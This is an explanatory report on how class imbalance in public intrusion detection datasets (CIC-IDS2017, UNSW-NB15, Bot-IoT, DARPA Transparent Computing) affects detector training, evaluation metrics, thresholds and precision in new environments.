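# Class imbalance in intrusion detection datasets and its effect on unseen environments

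## How intrusion detectors are trained and tested

An intrusion detector is a program that flags signs of attack in network traffic or in a computer's own activity. The most common kind in practice compares that activity with a list of known attack patterns, so it misses attacks that nobody has yet described. Researchers have therefore built detectors that learn from recordings of activity. Almost all the activity in these recordings is benign, meaning it comes from legitimate users and programs, and a few kinds of behaviour supply most of the examples. A large difference in the number of examples per category is called class imbalance. Detectors trained on these recordings often perform much worse on a network or machine that was not in their training data, and the question here is how much of that loss comes from imbalance. Answering it requires knowing what data detectors use, how they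 produce alerts and how researchers evaluate them.

### What a detector reads

A network detector usually runs on a separate device and monitors the traffic of many computers at once, while a host detector runs on the computer it protects. *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (Glass-Vanderlan, Iannacone and colleagues, 2018) describes the trade-off between them. The host detector can monitor what each program does, but an attacker who controls the machine can mislead it or switch it off. The network detector is harder to tamper with but has little information about what happens inside each machine.

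Most network intrusion detectors in the research literature use flow records. A flow record is a one-line summary of a conversation between two computers. It contains two addresses, two port numbers and a protocol, which together identify the conversation, followed by counts and timings. Encryption hides the content of packets but leaves these values readable, which is one reason for the growing reliance on flows described in *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026). Here are parts of two records from CIC-IDS2017, a dataset described below, as they appear in FKIE's *CIC IDS2017*, an entry in the German research institute's catalogue of security datasets.

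| Field | First flow | Second flow |
|---|---|---|
| Source address and port | 172.16.0.1, 44380 | 192.168.10.15, 50346 |
| Destination address and port | 192.168.10.50, 80 | 23.194.182.63, 80 |
| Protocol | 6 (TCP) | 6 (TCP) |
| Duration in microseconds | 5,185,118 | 259,762 |
| Packets out / back | 7 / 7 | 4 / 4 |
| Bytes out / back | 1,022 / 2,321 | 207 / 1,709 |
| Label | Web Attack – Brute Force | Benign |

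The first flow belongs to an attempt to guess passwords on a web server. The record doesn't include the password or the page, so a detector has to work from the five-second duration, the packet sizes and about 70 other statistics. The flow's source address is 172.16.0.1, the address under which the firewall passed outside attacks on to this server, according to the dataset makers' own page, the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)*. A model that sees addresses could learn to recognize this one without learning anything about attacks. A feature that separates attacks from benign traffic only because of how the dataset was made is a shortcut. To avoid this one, careful researchers delete the address columns before training.

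Host detectors traditionally read system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file. Many recent ones first assemble these events into a provenance graph. Its nodes are processes (running programs), files and network connections, and its edges are the events between them. A small invented example:

```
bash --starts--> uploader --reads--> /home/ana/report.txt
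                    |
                    +--connects to--> 203.0.113.7:443
```

For example, the shell `bash` starts a program, which reads a file and opens a connection to another computer. Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier (2026) explain in *PIDSMAKER*, a software framework for comparing host detectors of this kind, that nodes also have attributes such as a file path or command line, and that each edge has a type and a time. FKIE's *DARPA TC3* reproduces a logged event from April 2018 in which the program `vmstat` maps the library file `libdevstat.so.7` into memory, which gives one edge from a process to a file. Real graphs grow to millions of nodes.

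A backup tool and a tool for stealing documents could both produce exactly the graph above. To tell them apart, a detector needs some information about what is usual on that machine.

### From a record to an alert

Every detector first turns its input into features, a list of numbers for each flow or node. Flow records are already mostly numbers. Host detectors often convert file paths and command lines with a text-embedding method such as word2vec, which gives similar lists of numbers to words that occur in similar contexts.

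A supervised detector trains on examples labeled "attack" or "benign". A random forest, a common choice for flow records, consists of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as "did the flow last longer than four seconds?" Training picks questions whose answers separate the two labels. The score for a new flow is the share of trees that classify it as an attack. If the score passes a threshold, often one half, the detector raises an alert.

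An anomaly detector trains on activity that is benign, or presumed to be, and flags whatever departs from it. Velox, a host detector, learns to predict the type of each edge in a provenance graph from the attributes of the nodes. After training on benign days, it predicts unfamiliar events less accurately than familiar ones. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) describes the remaining steps. A node's score is the largest prediction error among its edges. To set the threshold, researchers run the trained model on more benign activity, the validation data, and take the highest score. Any node that later scores higher triggers an alert.

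Setting the threshold this way makes the false alarm rate depend on the number of validation nodes. If benign scores follow the same distribution in validation and testing, a benign test node exceeds the highest of N validation scores with probability 1/(N + 1), whatever the quality of the model. With 999 validation nodes, that is about one false alarm per 1,000 benign nodes, and with 99,999 it is about one per 100,000. When Moon and colleagues discarded part of the day of validation data for one trained model, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464, although the model and its test scores had not changed. In a new environment, it is doubtful that benign scores keep the same distribution, since different programs and users can shift them.

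Supervised training needs labelled attacks, which are hard to collect and soon out of date. An anomaly detector doesn't need them and can in principle catch new attacks, but it also raises alarms over benign behaviour that is rare. If its training data contains unnoticed attacks, it may accept similar ones as normal.

### The public datasets

Organisations seldom publish recordings of their own networks, largely for privacy reasons. Researchers instead rely on a handful of datasets from test networks, where scripts and traffic generators produced most of the activity.

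UNSW-NB15, a 2015 dataset from the University of New South Wales in Canberra, holds 2,540,044 flow records and nine types of attack. The university's page describes the benign part as "real modern normal activities". FKIE's *UNSW-NB15* lists the dataset as synthetic because a commercial traffic generator, IXIA PerfectStorm, generated both the benign and the malicious traffic. FKIE's description fits the set-up better. The recording covers 31 hours in two runs, with one attack per second in the first and ten per second in the second.

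The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, at the University of New Brunswick, recorded CIC-IDS2017 over five days in July 2017. Software generated the benign traffic from statistical profiles of 25 users' behaviour. Monday has no attacks, and on the other days the attacks ran at scheduled hours. The institute made CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, on Amazon's cloud, where 420 machines and 30 servers served as the victim organisation. The benign traffic again came from profiles, and many of the attack tools were the same. The institute's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* reports that the makers labelled flows using the attack schedule together with addresses, ports and protocol, so nobody judged each flow by hand.

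The standard data source for host detectors is Transparent Computing, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its third exercise (E3) took place in April 2018 and its fifth (E5) in May 2019. Five teams each supplied their own recording system, and the datasets are named after these systems: CADETS on FreeBSD, THEIA on Linux, ClearScope on Android, FiveDirections on Windows, and TRACE. In *DARPA Transparent Computing Program Data Release*, Keromytis (2018), the programme's manager, writes that in E3 a script ran a set of activities on each host before the attacks began, and that benign background traffic continued during the attacks. Keromytis also warns that the data is "practically guaranteed to be imperfect", because research prototypes produced it. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) describes the benign activity in both exercises as scripted.

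OpTC, from September 2019, scaled up the DARPA technology to 1,000 Windows 10 computers, with staged attacks on the last three days. FKIE's *OpTC* also lists its benign activity as synthetic. Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud (2025), in *A New Hope for DARPA OpTC*, found no documentation of how the makers generated this activity. In one log entry they reproduce, a Python program calls for the deletion of a scheduled task named "KickoffAutoLoginRandom", which suggests that a script logged the supposed users in.

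Researchers disagree about how much the scripting matters. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) compares the DARPA data with recordings from industry and criticises the victims' activities as too simple. *GRASP* (2026), which proposes a new anomaly detector, defends the repetition as representative of real operations, from central servers to machines that control physical equipment. That defence is plausible for a server that runs the same few jobs every night, but much less so for an office computer whose user installs new software. A good score on scripted data is weak evidence of how well a detector would work on such a computer.

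### Measuring performance

Suppose that a detector examines 10,000 events, of which 10 are attacks. Its results fit in a small table, the confusion matrix.

| | Detector raises an alert | Detector stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 8 true positives (TP) | 2 false negatives (FN) |
| Benign | 32 false positives (FP) | 9,958 true negatives (TN) |

The usual measures all come from these four numbers. The last column gives their values for a "detector" that never raises an alert.

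| Measure | Definition | This detector | Silent detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all events | 99.66% | 99.90% |
| True positive rate, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.0032 | 0 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.20 | undefined |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.32 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of the detection rates on attack and benign | 0.90 | 0.50 |
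| Matthews correlation coefficient | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.40 | undefined, by convention 0 |

When benign events far outnumber malicious ones, a detector that never raises an alert can have higher accuracy than one that catches attacks. The effect is extreme in DARPA's OpTC dataset. Anjum, Iqbal and Hamelin (2021), in *Analyzing the Usefulness of the DARPA OpTC Dataset in Cyber Threat Detection*, counted 292,367 malicious events among 17.4 billion, so a detector that labeled every event benign would be right more than 99.99% of the time.

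The silent detector's balanced accuracy is 0.5, which is chance level for two classes. The working detector scores 0.90, even though four out of five of its alerts are false. Those false alerts do lower its precision, F1 and Matthews coefficient. The Matthews coefficient runs from −1 (every decision wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (every decision right).

With more than two classes, average recall also depends on how the classes are weighted. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, trained a random forest to sort UNSW-NB15 flows into benign traffic and nine attack types. Average recall was 80.5% with each class weighted by its size and 38.2% with all ten weighted equally, which is what balanced accuracy means here. The model consistently classified only benign traffic and one attack type correctly.

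Two further measures do not require a fixed threshold. The area under the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign event. Average precision is Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ, where Pₙ and Rₙ are precision and recall at the nth threshold, ordered from highest to lowest. This is the average, over all attacks, of the precision when the threshold is set at each attack's score.

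The area under the ROC curve and average precision can differ widely. If 100 benign events have the highest scores among the same 10,000 events, and the ten attacks come directly after them, the area under the ROC curve is 0.99, because each attack still outranks 9,890 of the 9,990 benign events. Average precision is only about 0.05, because an analyst who works down the list meets 100 false alarms before the first attack. For this reason, *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) uses average precision as its main measure of ranking. It also reports attack detection precision, a more lenient measure common for host detectors, which gives credit for an attack as soon as the detector flags one part of it.

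Even a standard metric such as precision can be calculated in an unusual way. ThreaTrace, another host detector, raised 994 alarms on CADETS data, and Moon and colleagues found that only seven fell on nodes labelled as attack in ThreaTrace's own list, a precision of 0.007. The published scoring rule credits detections within two edges of a labelled node and ignores false alarms in the same neighbourhood, which raises the precision of the same 994 alarms to 0.938.

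### Splitting the data

A fair test uses data that was not used in training. The simplest method is to shuffle all the records and use, say, 70% for training and 30% for testing. Ten-fold cross-validation is a variant that splits the shuffled data into ten parts and uses each part once as the test set.

Randomly splitting network flows into training and test sets can inflate a detector's score because many flows are nearly identical. One run of a password-guessing tool leaves thousands of similar flows, and a random split puts some in each set, so a detector can score well by recognising a run it has already seen. Campos compared random splits of CIC-IDS2017 with a stricter scheme that holds out whole attack campaigns. The best F1 for telling attack from benign fell from 0.997 with random splits to 0.596 with the stricter scheme. Leakage between the training and test sets probably explains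 much of that fall, but two other differences may have contributed. Some held-out campaigns used a tool that was absent from the training data, and only the stricter runs trained on a subsample of the benign flows.

With a split by time, a detector trains on all data up to a certain date and is tested on what follows, just as a deployed detector has to handle data recorded after its training. Guerra and colleagues reserve the final period of each recording for the test and make every choice beforehand, including the threshold and which saved version of the model to use. However, Moon and colleagues found that in the released code of four host detectors, including Velox and ThreaTrace, attack labels from the test period influenced such choices. When they removed that influence from four configurations in the PIDSMaker framework, attack detection precision dropped by 0.16 to 0.33.

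A split by time still tests the detector on the network or machine where it was trained. Only a cross-dataset test, which trains the detector on one dataset and tests it on another without retraining, approximates a move to a new environment. Both datasets must have the same features and comparable labels, so researchers often pair CIC-IDS2017 with CSE-CIC-IDS2018. This pair is a mild test because both datasets share a maker, method and attack tools. They also differ in network layout, traffic mix and attack runs, so researchers cannot tell from a lower score on the second dataset alone which difference caused it.

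## Four meanings of class imbalance

Researchers use the term "class imbalance" for at least four properties of intrusion data, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for another. Suppose that a company records activity at its head office, trains a detector on the recordings and installs it at a branch office. Any of the following could cause trouble:

- Attack rarity: the recordings contain few attacks and a great deal of benign activity.
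- Attack-type imbalance: most of the attacks are attempts to guess passwords, and only a handful are of any other type.
- Within-class imbalance: a few programs produce almost all the benign activity, while an accounting program that runs once a quarter produces very little.
- Coverage gap: the branch uses a drawing program that nobody at head office has installed.

A developer can copy the few accounting program events in the training data or give them more weight, but can't do either for the drawing program because the data contains no events from it.

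### Few attacks, and very few of some types

*Probabilistic Diagnostic Tests for Degradation Problems in Supervised Learning* (2020) describes the imbalance ratio as the usual measure of imbalance between classes. Here it means the number of examples in the largest category divided by the number in the smallest. The table below gives the ratio for three datasets. The counts for UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2017 come from Campos, and those for NF-BoT-IoT-v2 come from *Towards a Standard Feature Set for Network Intrusion Detection System Datasets* (Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann, 2021).

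| | UNSW-NB15 | CIC-IDS2017 | NF-BoT-IoT-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign flows | 2,218,764 | 2,271,320 | 135,037 |
| Attack flows | 321,283 | 556,556 | 37,628,460 |
| Ratio between benign and attack | 6.9 | 4.1 | 279 |
| Most common attack type | Generic, 215,481 | Denial of service, 251,723 | Distributed denial of service, 18,331,847 |
| Rarest attack type | Worms, 174 | SQL injection, 21 | Theft, 2,431 |
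| Ratio between these attack types | 1,238 | 11,987 | 7,541 |

In UNSW-NB15, benign flows outnumber attacks by only seven to one, a mild imbalance. The imbalance among attack types is much larger, and benign flows outnumber worms (programs that copy themselves to other computers) by about 12,750 to one. In CIC-IDS2017, the ratio of benign flows to SQL injections, which insert database commands through a web form, is about 108,000 to one. An imbalance ratio therefore means little unless its author names the two categories it compares. The ratio also depends on how finely the labels divide the attacks. Campos merged five denial-of-service tools into one class, and counting the tools separately would lower the ratio between attack types in CIC-IDS2017.

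The ratio also doesn't show how many examples there are. *A Novel Resampling Technique for Imbalanced Dataset Optimization* (2020) distinguishes relative imbalance, where a category is well represented but other examples outnumber it, from absolute imbalance, where the category has too few examples. Recording ten times as much benign traffic would multiply the ratio by ten but leave the number of attack examples unchanged.

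By Campos's count, the 21 SQL injections and the 128,025 distributed denial-of-service flows in the same dataset each come from a single attack campaign. A detector trained on both therefore has examples from only one campaign of each type, although one category is about 6,000 times larger. Flow counts can make a common attack type look much better represented than it is.

Small counts are also sensitive to labelling. Campos kept only successful attacks in a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, which left 18 flows of cross-site scripting (planting a script in a web page) instead of 652.

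Rarity alone does not determine how hard an attack is to detect. Sarhan and colleagues trained an extra-trees classifier, a close relative of the random forest, on UNSW-NB15 with two sets of features. It recognised 5% of the worms with the original features and 86% with 43 features in NetFlow format, a widely used standard for flow records, although the number of worm flows fell slightly, from 174 to 164. With the same NetFlow features, it recognised only 31% of the "Analysis" attacks, which had 14 times as many examples. Flows from the same attack campaign could apparently appear in both the training and test data, so all these figures may be too high. Even so, the improvement for worms came from changing the features, without additional examples.

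### When benign traffic is the rare class

The usual imbalance is reversed in NF-BoT-IoT-v2, where only 0.36% of the flows are benign. The underlying dataset, Bot-IoT, comes from a test network at UNSW Canberra. *Towards the Development of Realistic Botnet Dataset in the Internet of Things* (2018) describes a network of five simulated smart-home devices (including a fridge and a thermostat), some ordinary servers and four attacking machines. A traffic generator added more benign traffic.

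Attacks dominate the dataset because its makers counted flow records. Denial-of-service attacks try to overwhelm a machine with requests, so even a short one can leave millions of records. The two denial-of-service categories together make up 93% of the dataset. That share depends heavily on the attack tools and is almost no guide to how often attacks occur on a real network.

On this dataset, a detector that never raises an alert has an accuracy of 0.36%, and one that flags every flow has an accuracy of 99.64%. The F1 of the detector that flags everything is even higher:

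F1 = 2 × 0.9964 × 1 / (0.9964 + 1) = 0.9982

*On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Layeghy and Portmann, 2022) reports an F1 of exactly 99.82% for both a random forest and an extra-trees classifier on a sample with the same class proportions. Those scores are therefore no evidence that either model could recognise benign traffic.

However, the extra-trees classifier tested by Sarhan and colleagues correctly recognised 99.76% of the benign flows in NF-BoT-IoT-v2. The relative imbalance is extreme, but 135,037 benign flows are enough in absolute terms, at least for recognising more traffic from the same test network.

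The 0.36% figure applies only to this version. *E-GraphSAGE* (2021), which proposes a graph-based network detector, used two smaller versions. Luay, Layeghy and colleagues (2025) produced a third NetFlow version in *Temporal Analysis of NetFlow Datasets for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. For the full original version, the table combines the makers' count of benign records with the total from the survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025).

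| Version | Benign flows | All flows | Benign share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot-IoT, full | 9,543 | 73.4 million | 0.01% |
| Bot-IoT, subset | 477 | 3,668,522 | 0.01% |
| NF-BoT-IoT | 13,859 | 600,100 | 2.31% |
| NF-BoT-IoT-v2 | 135,037 | 37,763,497 | 0.36% |
| NF-BoT-IoT-v3 | 51,989 | 16,933,808 | 0.31% |

The benign share differs almost 180-fold between versions of one dataset. Part of the difficulty is that what counts as one flow depends on the extraction tool's settings. Luay and colleagues note that their tool by default exports a flow at least every two minutes, so an hour-long connection would produce at least 30 records. Anyone comparing imbalance across studies has to check that the studies used the same version of a dataset.

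The few benign records are also unevenly split across protocols. Of the 9,543 in the original, 7,225 use UDP, 1,750 use TCP, and one uses RARP, an old protocol for assigning addresses. A detector could do well on benign traffic overall and still fail on every protocol except UDP.

### Groups inside the benign label

UNSW-NB15 divides its attacks into nine types but puts all 2.2 million benign flows under one label, so class counts cannot show within-class imbalance. Measuring it requires a smaller unit than the class. The unit used here is the behaviour group, which is the activity of one program under one runtime configuration and workload. For example, a database server answering queries by day and the same server running its nightly backup are two behaviour groups. With only one benign label, researchers have to reconstruct these groups from program names, command lines and similar clues.

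An average over a whole class can hide a failure on a small group within it. In an example from *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026), one group has 90% of a class's examples and a recall of 0.95, and the other has 10% and a recall of 0.10. Recall for the class is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865, but it is 0.525 if both groups count equally. Although the example concerns the minority class, the same arithmetic applies to benign activity, where recall is the share of benign events that the detector does not flag. Maxson and colleagues also warn that some small groups are very easy to classify, so a benign program's rarity alone does not show that a detector will flag it.

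Older work in machine learning calls such small groups small disjuncts. According to *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025), Jo and Japkowicz argued that unequal class sizes cause harm by creating small disjuncts and are not a problem in themselves. *A Survey of Predictive Modelling under Imbalanced Distributions* (2015) considers class imbalance partly responsible for the concentration of errors in small disjuncts, since making the class sizes more equal reduced that concentration.

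This argument is mostly about small groups in the minority class. *Probabilistic Diagnostic Tests for Degradation Problems in Supervised Learning* extends it to the majority class, which is the benign class in most intrusion data. Equalising the class sizes is unlikely to help much there. If a developer randomly discards half of the benign flows, the quarterly accounting program also loses about half of its events, so its share of the benign data stays roughly the same.

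### Entropy, and what it fails to measure

An imbalance ratio uses only the largest and smallest categories. Normalised entropy uses all of them. For k categories with shares p₁ to pₖ, it is

H = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln k

Normalized entropy is 1 when all categories are equally common and approaches 0 as one category's share approaches 100%. Suppose a provenance graph has 1,000 nodes: 800 processes, 150 files and 50 network connections. If pᵢ is each category's share of the nodes, the three terms −pᵢ ln pᵢ are 0.179, 0.285 and 0.150, which add up to 0.613. Dividing by ln 3, or 1.099, gives 0.56.

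In *No Data?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) apply this measure to node types and event types in six DARPA recordings. A single type often makes up more than half of the nodes or events, and in some cases more than 80%. They treat this unevenness as a sign that some system behaviours are underrepresented. But a node's type does not identify the program it belongs to, as three invented recordings show.

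| Recording | Processes | Files | Connections | Programs | Entropy of node types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A backup program | 800 | 150 | 50 | 1 | 0.56 |
| The same program, copying more files to more servers | 500 | 300 | 200 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Forty different programs | 800 | 150 | 50 | 40 | 0.56 |

Entropy rises sharply from the first recording to the second, although both contain only the backup program. The third recording has forty times as many programs as the first but the same entropy. Higher node-type entropy, which Huang and colleagues obtained by adding synthetic graphs, is therefore not evidence of a wider range of programs.

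Their results on real data fit this. NodLink, a host detector that looks for anomalous processes, had a balanced accuracy of only 0.47 on THEIA's E3 recording, where the node types are almost even (entropy 0.91). It reached 0.73 on THEIA's E5 recording, where the entropy is 0.24. An even mix of node types therefore doesn't guarantee good detection. The comparison doesn't show that an even mix is harmful, because the attacks in the two recordings also differ.

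The mix of types may still matter for some detectors. Velox, for instance, learns by predicting edge types, so a very common type gets most of the weight in training. *How Far Should We Need to Go* suggests that having mostly process nodes on a cloud server made benign and malicious activity harder to tell apart. That would be a further kind of imbalance, separate from how many programs the detector has seen.

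Measuring within-class imbalance requires using behaviour groups as the categories in the formula. If one group supplies 97% of the events and three others supply 1% each, normalised entropy is 0.12. The number of groups also needs to be reported, because a recording of two equally common programs scores the maximum of 1, while a far more varied recording of a hundred programs with uneven shares might score 0.6.

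### Behaviour with no training examples

Entropy cannot reveal a coverage gap. A group without examples has a share of zero and adds nothing to the sum, so a recording of three equally common programs scores 1 whether the branch office runs only those three or thirty others as well. Measuring coverage requires a sample from the new environment. The simplest measure is the share of test behaviour that never occurs in training:

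unseen share = test events from groups with no training examples / all test events

One can also measure the unseen share by groups instead of events, and the two results may differ widely. If 10 of a branch office's 50 behaviour groups are new but produce only 1% of the events, the unseen share is 20% by groups and 1% by events. Even 1% means 10,000 unfamiliar events in every million.

*How Far Should We Need to Go* applies a similar measure to individual log entries, calculating the proportion of each process's entries that are unknown. In DARPA's E3 data, more than 96% of processes had less than 20% unknown entries. On one real computer, only about 65% of processes were below that level, and about 20% had only unknown entries. One computer can't represent all of industry, but the difference is large and consistent with the E3 scripts repeating the same activities.

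Such figures depend on what counts as the same behaviour. A program might write to `/tmp/a91f` on Monday and to `/tmp/c07e` on Tuesday. Tuesday's event is new if the full path has to match, but familiar if only the program and directory have to match. Requiring an exact match can therefore make routine events count as new, but matching too loosely can hide a real change in configuration.

Attacks can have coverage gaps too. In NSL-KDD, an older network benchmark, 17 of the 39 attack types appear only in the test set (Chen, Tran and colleagues, 2021, *Data Curation and Quality Assurance for Machine Learning-Based Cyber Intrusion Detection*). A supervised detector has no examples of these types to learn from, no matter how its developer weights the other 22.

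### What affects an anomaly detector

The number and mix of attacks in a recording don't affect what an anomaly detector learns from purely benign data, or a threshold that depends only on benign validation data. The make-up of the benign data matters a great deal, because training usually minimises the average error over all examples. If an accounting program supplies 10 of a million events, it has a weight of one in 100,000 in that average, so the model can predict it badly with almost no increase in the average error. A drawing program that supplies no events has no weight at all. Either program may then look anomalous when the detector is running.

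*How Far Should We Need to Go* found that both rare and new activity caused false alarms on a Windows computer whose activity changed every day. The detectors were trained on one day of data and tested on the following week. For two of them, Magic and Flash, about half of the false alarms came from activity that was present but rare in the training data. In one case, the Windows process `svchost.exe` hosted more than 2,000 scripts that collected hardware information, and all the script nodes became false alarms. Other false alarms came from activity absent from the training data, such as a user downloading a large number of images during an online meeting.

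One result seems to contradict the claim that attack counts do not matter to anomaly detectors trained only on benign traffic. Layeghy and Portmann trained three such detectors, yet F1 was very poor on NF-BoT-IoT-v2 and NF-ToN-IoT-v2, which both contain more attacks than benign flows. They attributed this to the ratio of attacks to benign flows. With no attacks in training, the ratio could only have acted indirectly, by limiting the amount of benign training data and by affecting F1 through the test set. A sample of one million flows from NF-BoT-IoT-v2, the size they used, contains only about 3,600 benign flows.

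Scarcity can't explain the result on NF-ToN-IoT-v2, because the same sample would contain about 360,000 benign flows. The ratio wasn't the only problem there either. After Layeghy and Portmann balanced the two labels, the best of the three detectors reached an F1 of 57% on that dataset, below the 67% that flagging every flow in a balanced test set would give.

Attack counts can matter directly when the training data is only presumed benign. *How Far Should We Need to Go* describes a computer that an attacker had entered before anyone installed a detector, so four days of training data included the attack. NodLink still flagged 95% of the malicious processes. The paper attributes this to those processes being a small minority of the activity. The other four detectors caught at most a quarter of the malicious nodes.

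## Rare attacks, base rates and decision thresholds

Rare attacks have little weight when a supervised detector is trained to minimise average error, just as rare programs have little weight when an anomaly detector is trained. Suppose that 10,000 training flows include 100 attacks, and that 40 of these attacks have exactly the same features as 200 of the benign flows. The detector has to treat all 240 flows alike. Flagging them causes 200 errors and not flagging them causes 40, so the trained detector doesn't flag them and misses 40% of the attacks. With a tenth as much benign traffic in the recording, only about 20 benign flows would match those 40 attacks, and the detector would flag the whole group. *Bayes Imbalance Impact Index* (2019) describes this trade-off, in which assigning overlapping examples to the more common class usually raises overall accuracy.

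### How rarity moves the threshold

If a is the share of attacks in the training data, then

average error = a × (error on attacks) + (1 − a) × (error on benign events)

If one example in 1,000 is an attack, missing every attack adds 0.001 to the average error, about as much as a false positive rate of 0.1%. Most detectors train on a smoother measure of error than a count of mistakes, but each class still counts in proportion to its share of the examples.

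In *Severe Class Imbalance*, Drummond and Holte (2005) use this calculation to argue that better algorithms cannot solve the problem. Suppose the scores of attacks and of benign events each follow a bell curve, and the best threshold classifies 90% of each correctly when the classes are equally common. The figures below show how the threshold with the fewest errors performs as benign events become more common, with their example extended to 1,000 benign events per attack.

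| Benign events per attack | Attacks caught | False positive rate | Errors avoided, compared with never raising an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 80% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5% | 50% |
| 50 | 40% | 0.25% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 0.0035% | 4% |

The calculation assumes perfect knowledge of both curves, so the effect doesn't come from a shortage of attack examples. In every row, a random attack outranks a random benign event 96.5% of the time, so the scores are equally good and only the threshold has moved. The effect also depends on overlap between the classes. If attacks have feature values that no benign event shares, a detector can catch them all at any ratio. *Data Quality Toolkit* (2021) also notes that a high imbalance ratio can be harmless when the classes are well represented and don't overlap.

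Counting errors treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad, which few organisations would accept. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the threshold that minimises cost instead. If correct decisions cost nothing, the detector should raise an alert when the probability of an attack is at least

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

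If a missed attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, this threshold is about 0.001. In the last row of the table, the detector would then again catch 90% of attacks, but it would also flag 10% of benign events, or 100 for every attack that occurs.

The same arithmetic applies to attack types. The average error is the sum of each class's error multiplied by its share of the examples. Worms make up 0.007% of UNSW-NB15, so a model that misclassifies every one of them loses 0.007 percentage points of accuracy. *Benchmarking datasets for Anomaly-based Network Intrusion Detection* (2018) compared classifiers on the original and a balanced version of the older NSL-KDD data, and concluded that the imbalance hampers recognition of two rare categories, break-ins from another computer and attempts to gain administrator rights. Mistaking one attack type for another matters less if the detector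 only has to raise an alert, but mistaking a rare type for benign traffic is still a missed attack.

Attack-type imbalance can also make a detector look better where it was tested than it will be elsewhere. Suppose it catches 99% of password-guessing attempts and 30% of other attacks. If password guessing makes up 98% of attacks at the head office where it was tested, overall recall there is 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.98. At a branch where password guessing makes up 40% of attacks, recall is 0.58, although the detector catches the same share of each type.

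### Precision and the base rate

The base rate, b, is the share of attacks among all the events that a detector examines in use. Out of N events, bN are attacks, and the detector flags bN × TPR of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. It also flags (1 − b)N × FPR benign events, where FPR is the false positive rate. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts cancels N:

precision = b × TPR / [b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR]

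Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this formula to a hypothetical office with a few dozen computers that log a million records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving ten records, give a base rate of 20 in a million. If the detector catches every intrusion and its false positive rate is 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of its alerts are correct. Catching only 70% of intrusions lowers this precision to 58%, while raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor, and expected staff to start ignoring a detector when half of its alerts are false. He based that expectation on studies of operators in power stations and factories, because no such experiments had been done with security staff.

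The base rate depends on what counts as one event. Drummond and Holte recommend coarser units when imbalance is severe, and cite a fraud detector that classified whole days of phone use instead of single calls. Intrusion detectors could classify a whole day of a computer's activity. That would raise the base rate, but an analyst would then have to search the day's activity for the attack.

A recent result shows how good detection rates can go with poor precision. *How Far Should We Need to Go* tested Kairos, a host detector that scores the edges of a provenance graph, on an isolated Windows computer where the researchers had planted a backdoor. Kairos normally flags whole graphs, so they adapted it to flag nodes. It caught 42 of the 44 malicious nodes and raised 2,821 false alarms among 23,573 benign ones. The true positive rate is 0.955, the false positive rate 0.120 and the base rate 44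 / 23,617 = 0.00186, so

precision = 0.00186 × 0.955 / (0.00186 × 0.955 + 0.99814 × 0.120) ≈ 0.015

Only about 1.5% of the alerts were correct, although balanced accuracy was 0.92. For half the alerts to be correct, false alarms would have to fall from 2,821 to 42. A false positive rate of 12% is so damaging because attacks are rare, but their rarity does not explain why the rate was that high. A plausible cause is unfamiliar benign activity, since the training data covered only system start-up.

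Precision can also collapse when a detector moves to a place where attacks are rarer, even if its error rates stay the same. Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection*, combined a small neural network with a decision tree to detect floods of traffic aimed at industrial plants. They set the threshold with a false-positive budget, the largest share of benign validation data that the detector may flag. With a 1% budget, 98.8% of alerts were correct on test data in which a third of the examples were attacks. The table gives the precision they calculated for lower base rates.

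| Base rate | Precision, 1% budget | Precision, 0.1% budget |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.6% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 62.4% | 97.5% |
| 0.1% | 14.1% | 79.5% |

At 340 flows per second, the looser budget produces about 7,400 false alerts an hour and the stricter one 313. The stricter budget raises the share of missed attacks only from 0.08% to 0.11%. Precision can fall from 98.8% to 14.1% solely because attacks are rarer, which could be mistaken for a failure to generalise. Anyone who compares precision or F1 across environments therefore needs to know the attack share in each test set.

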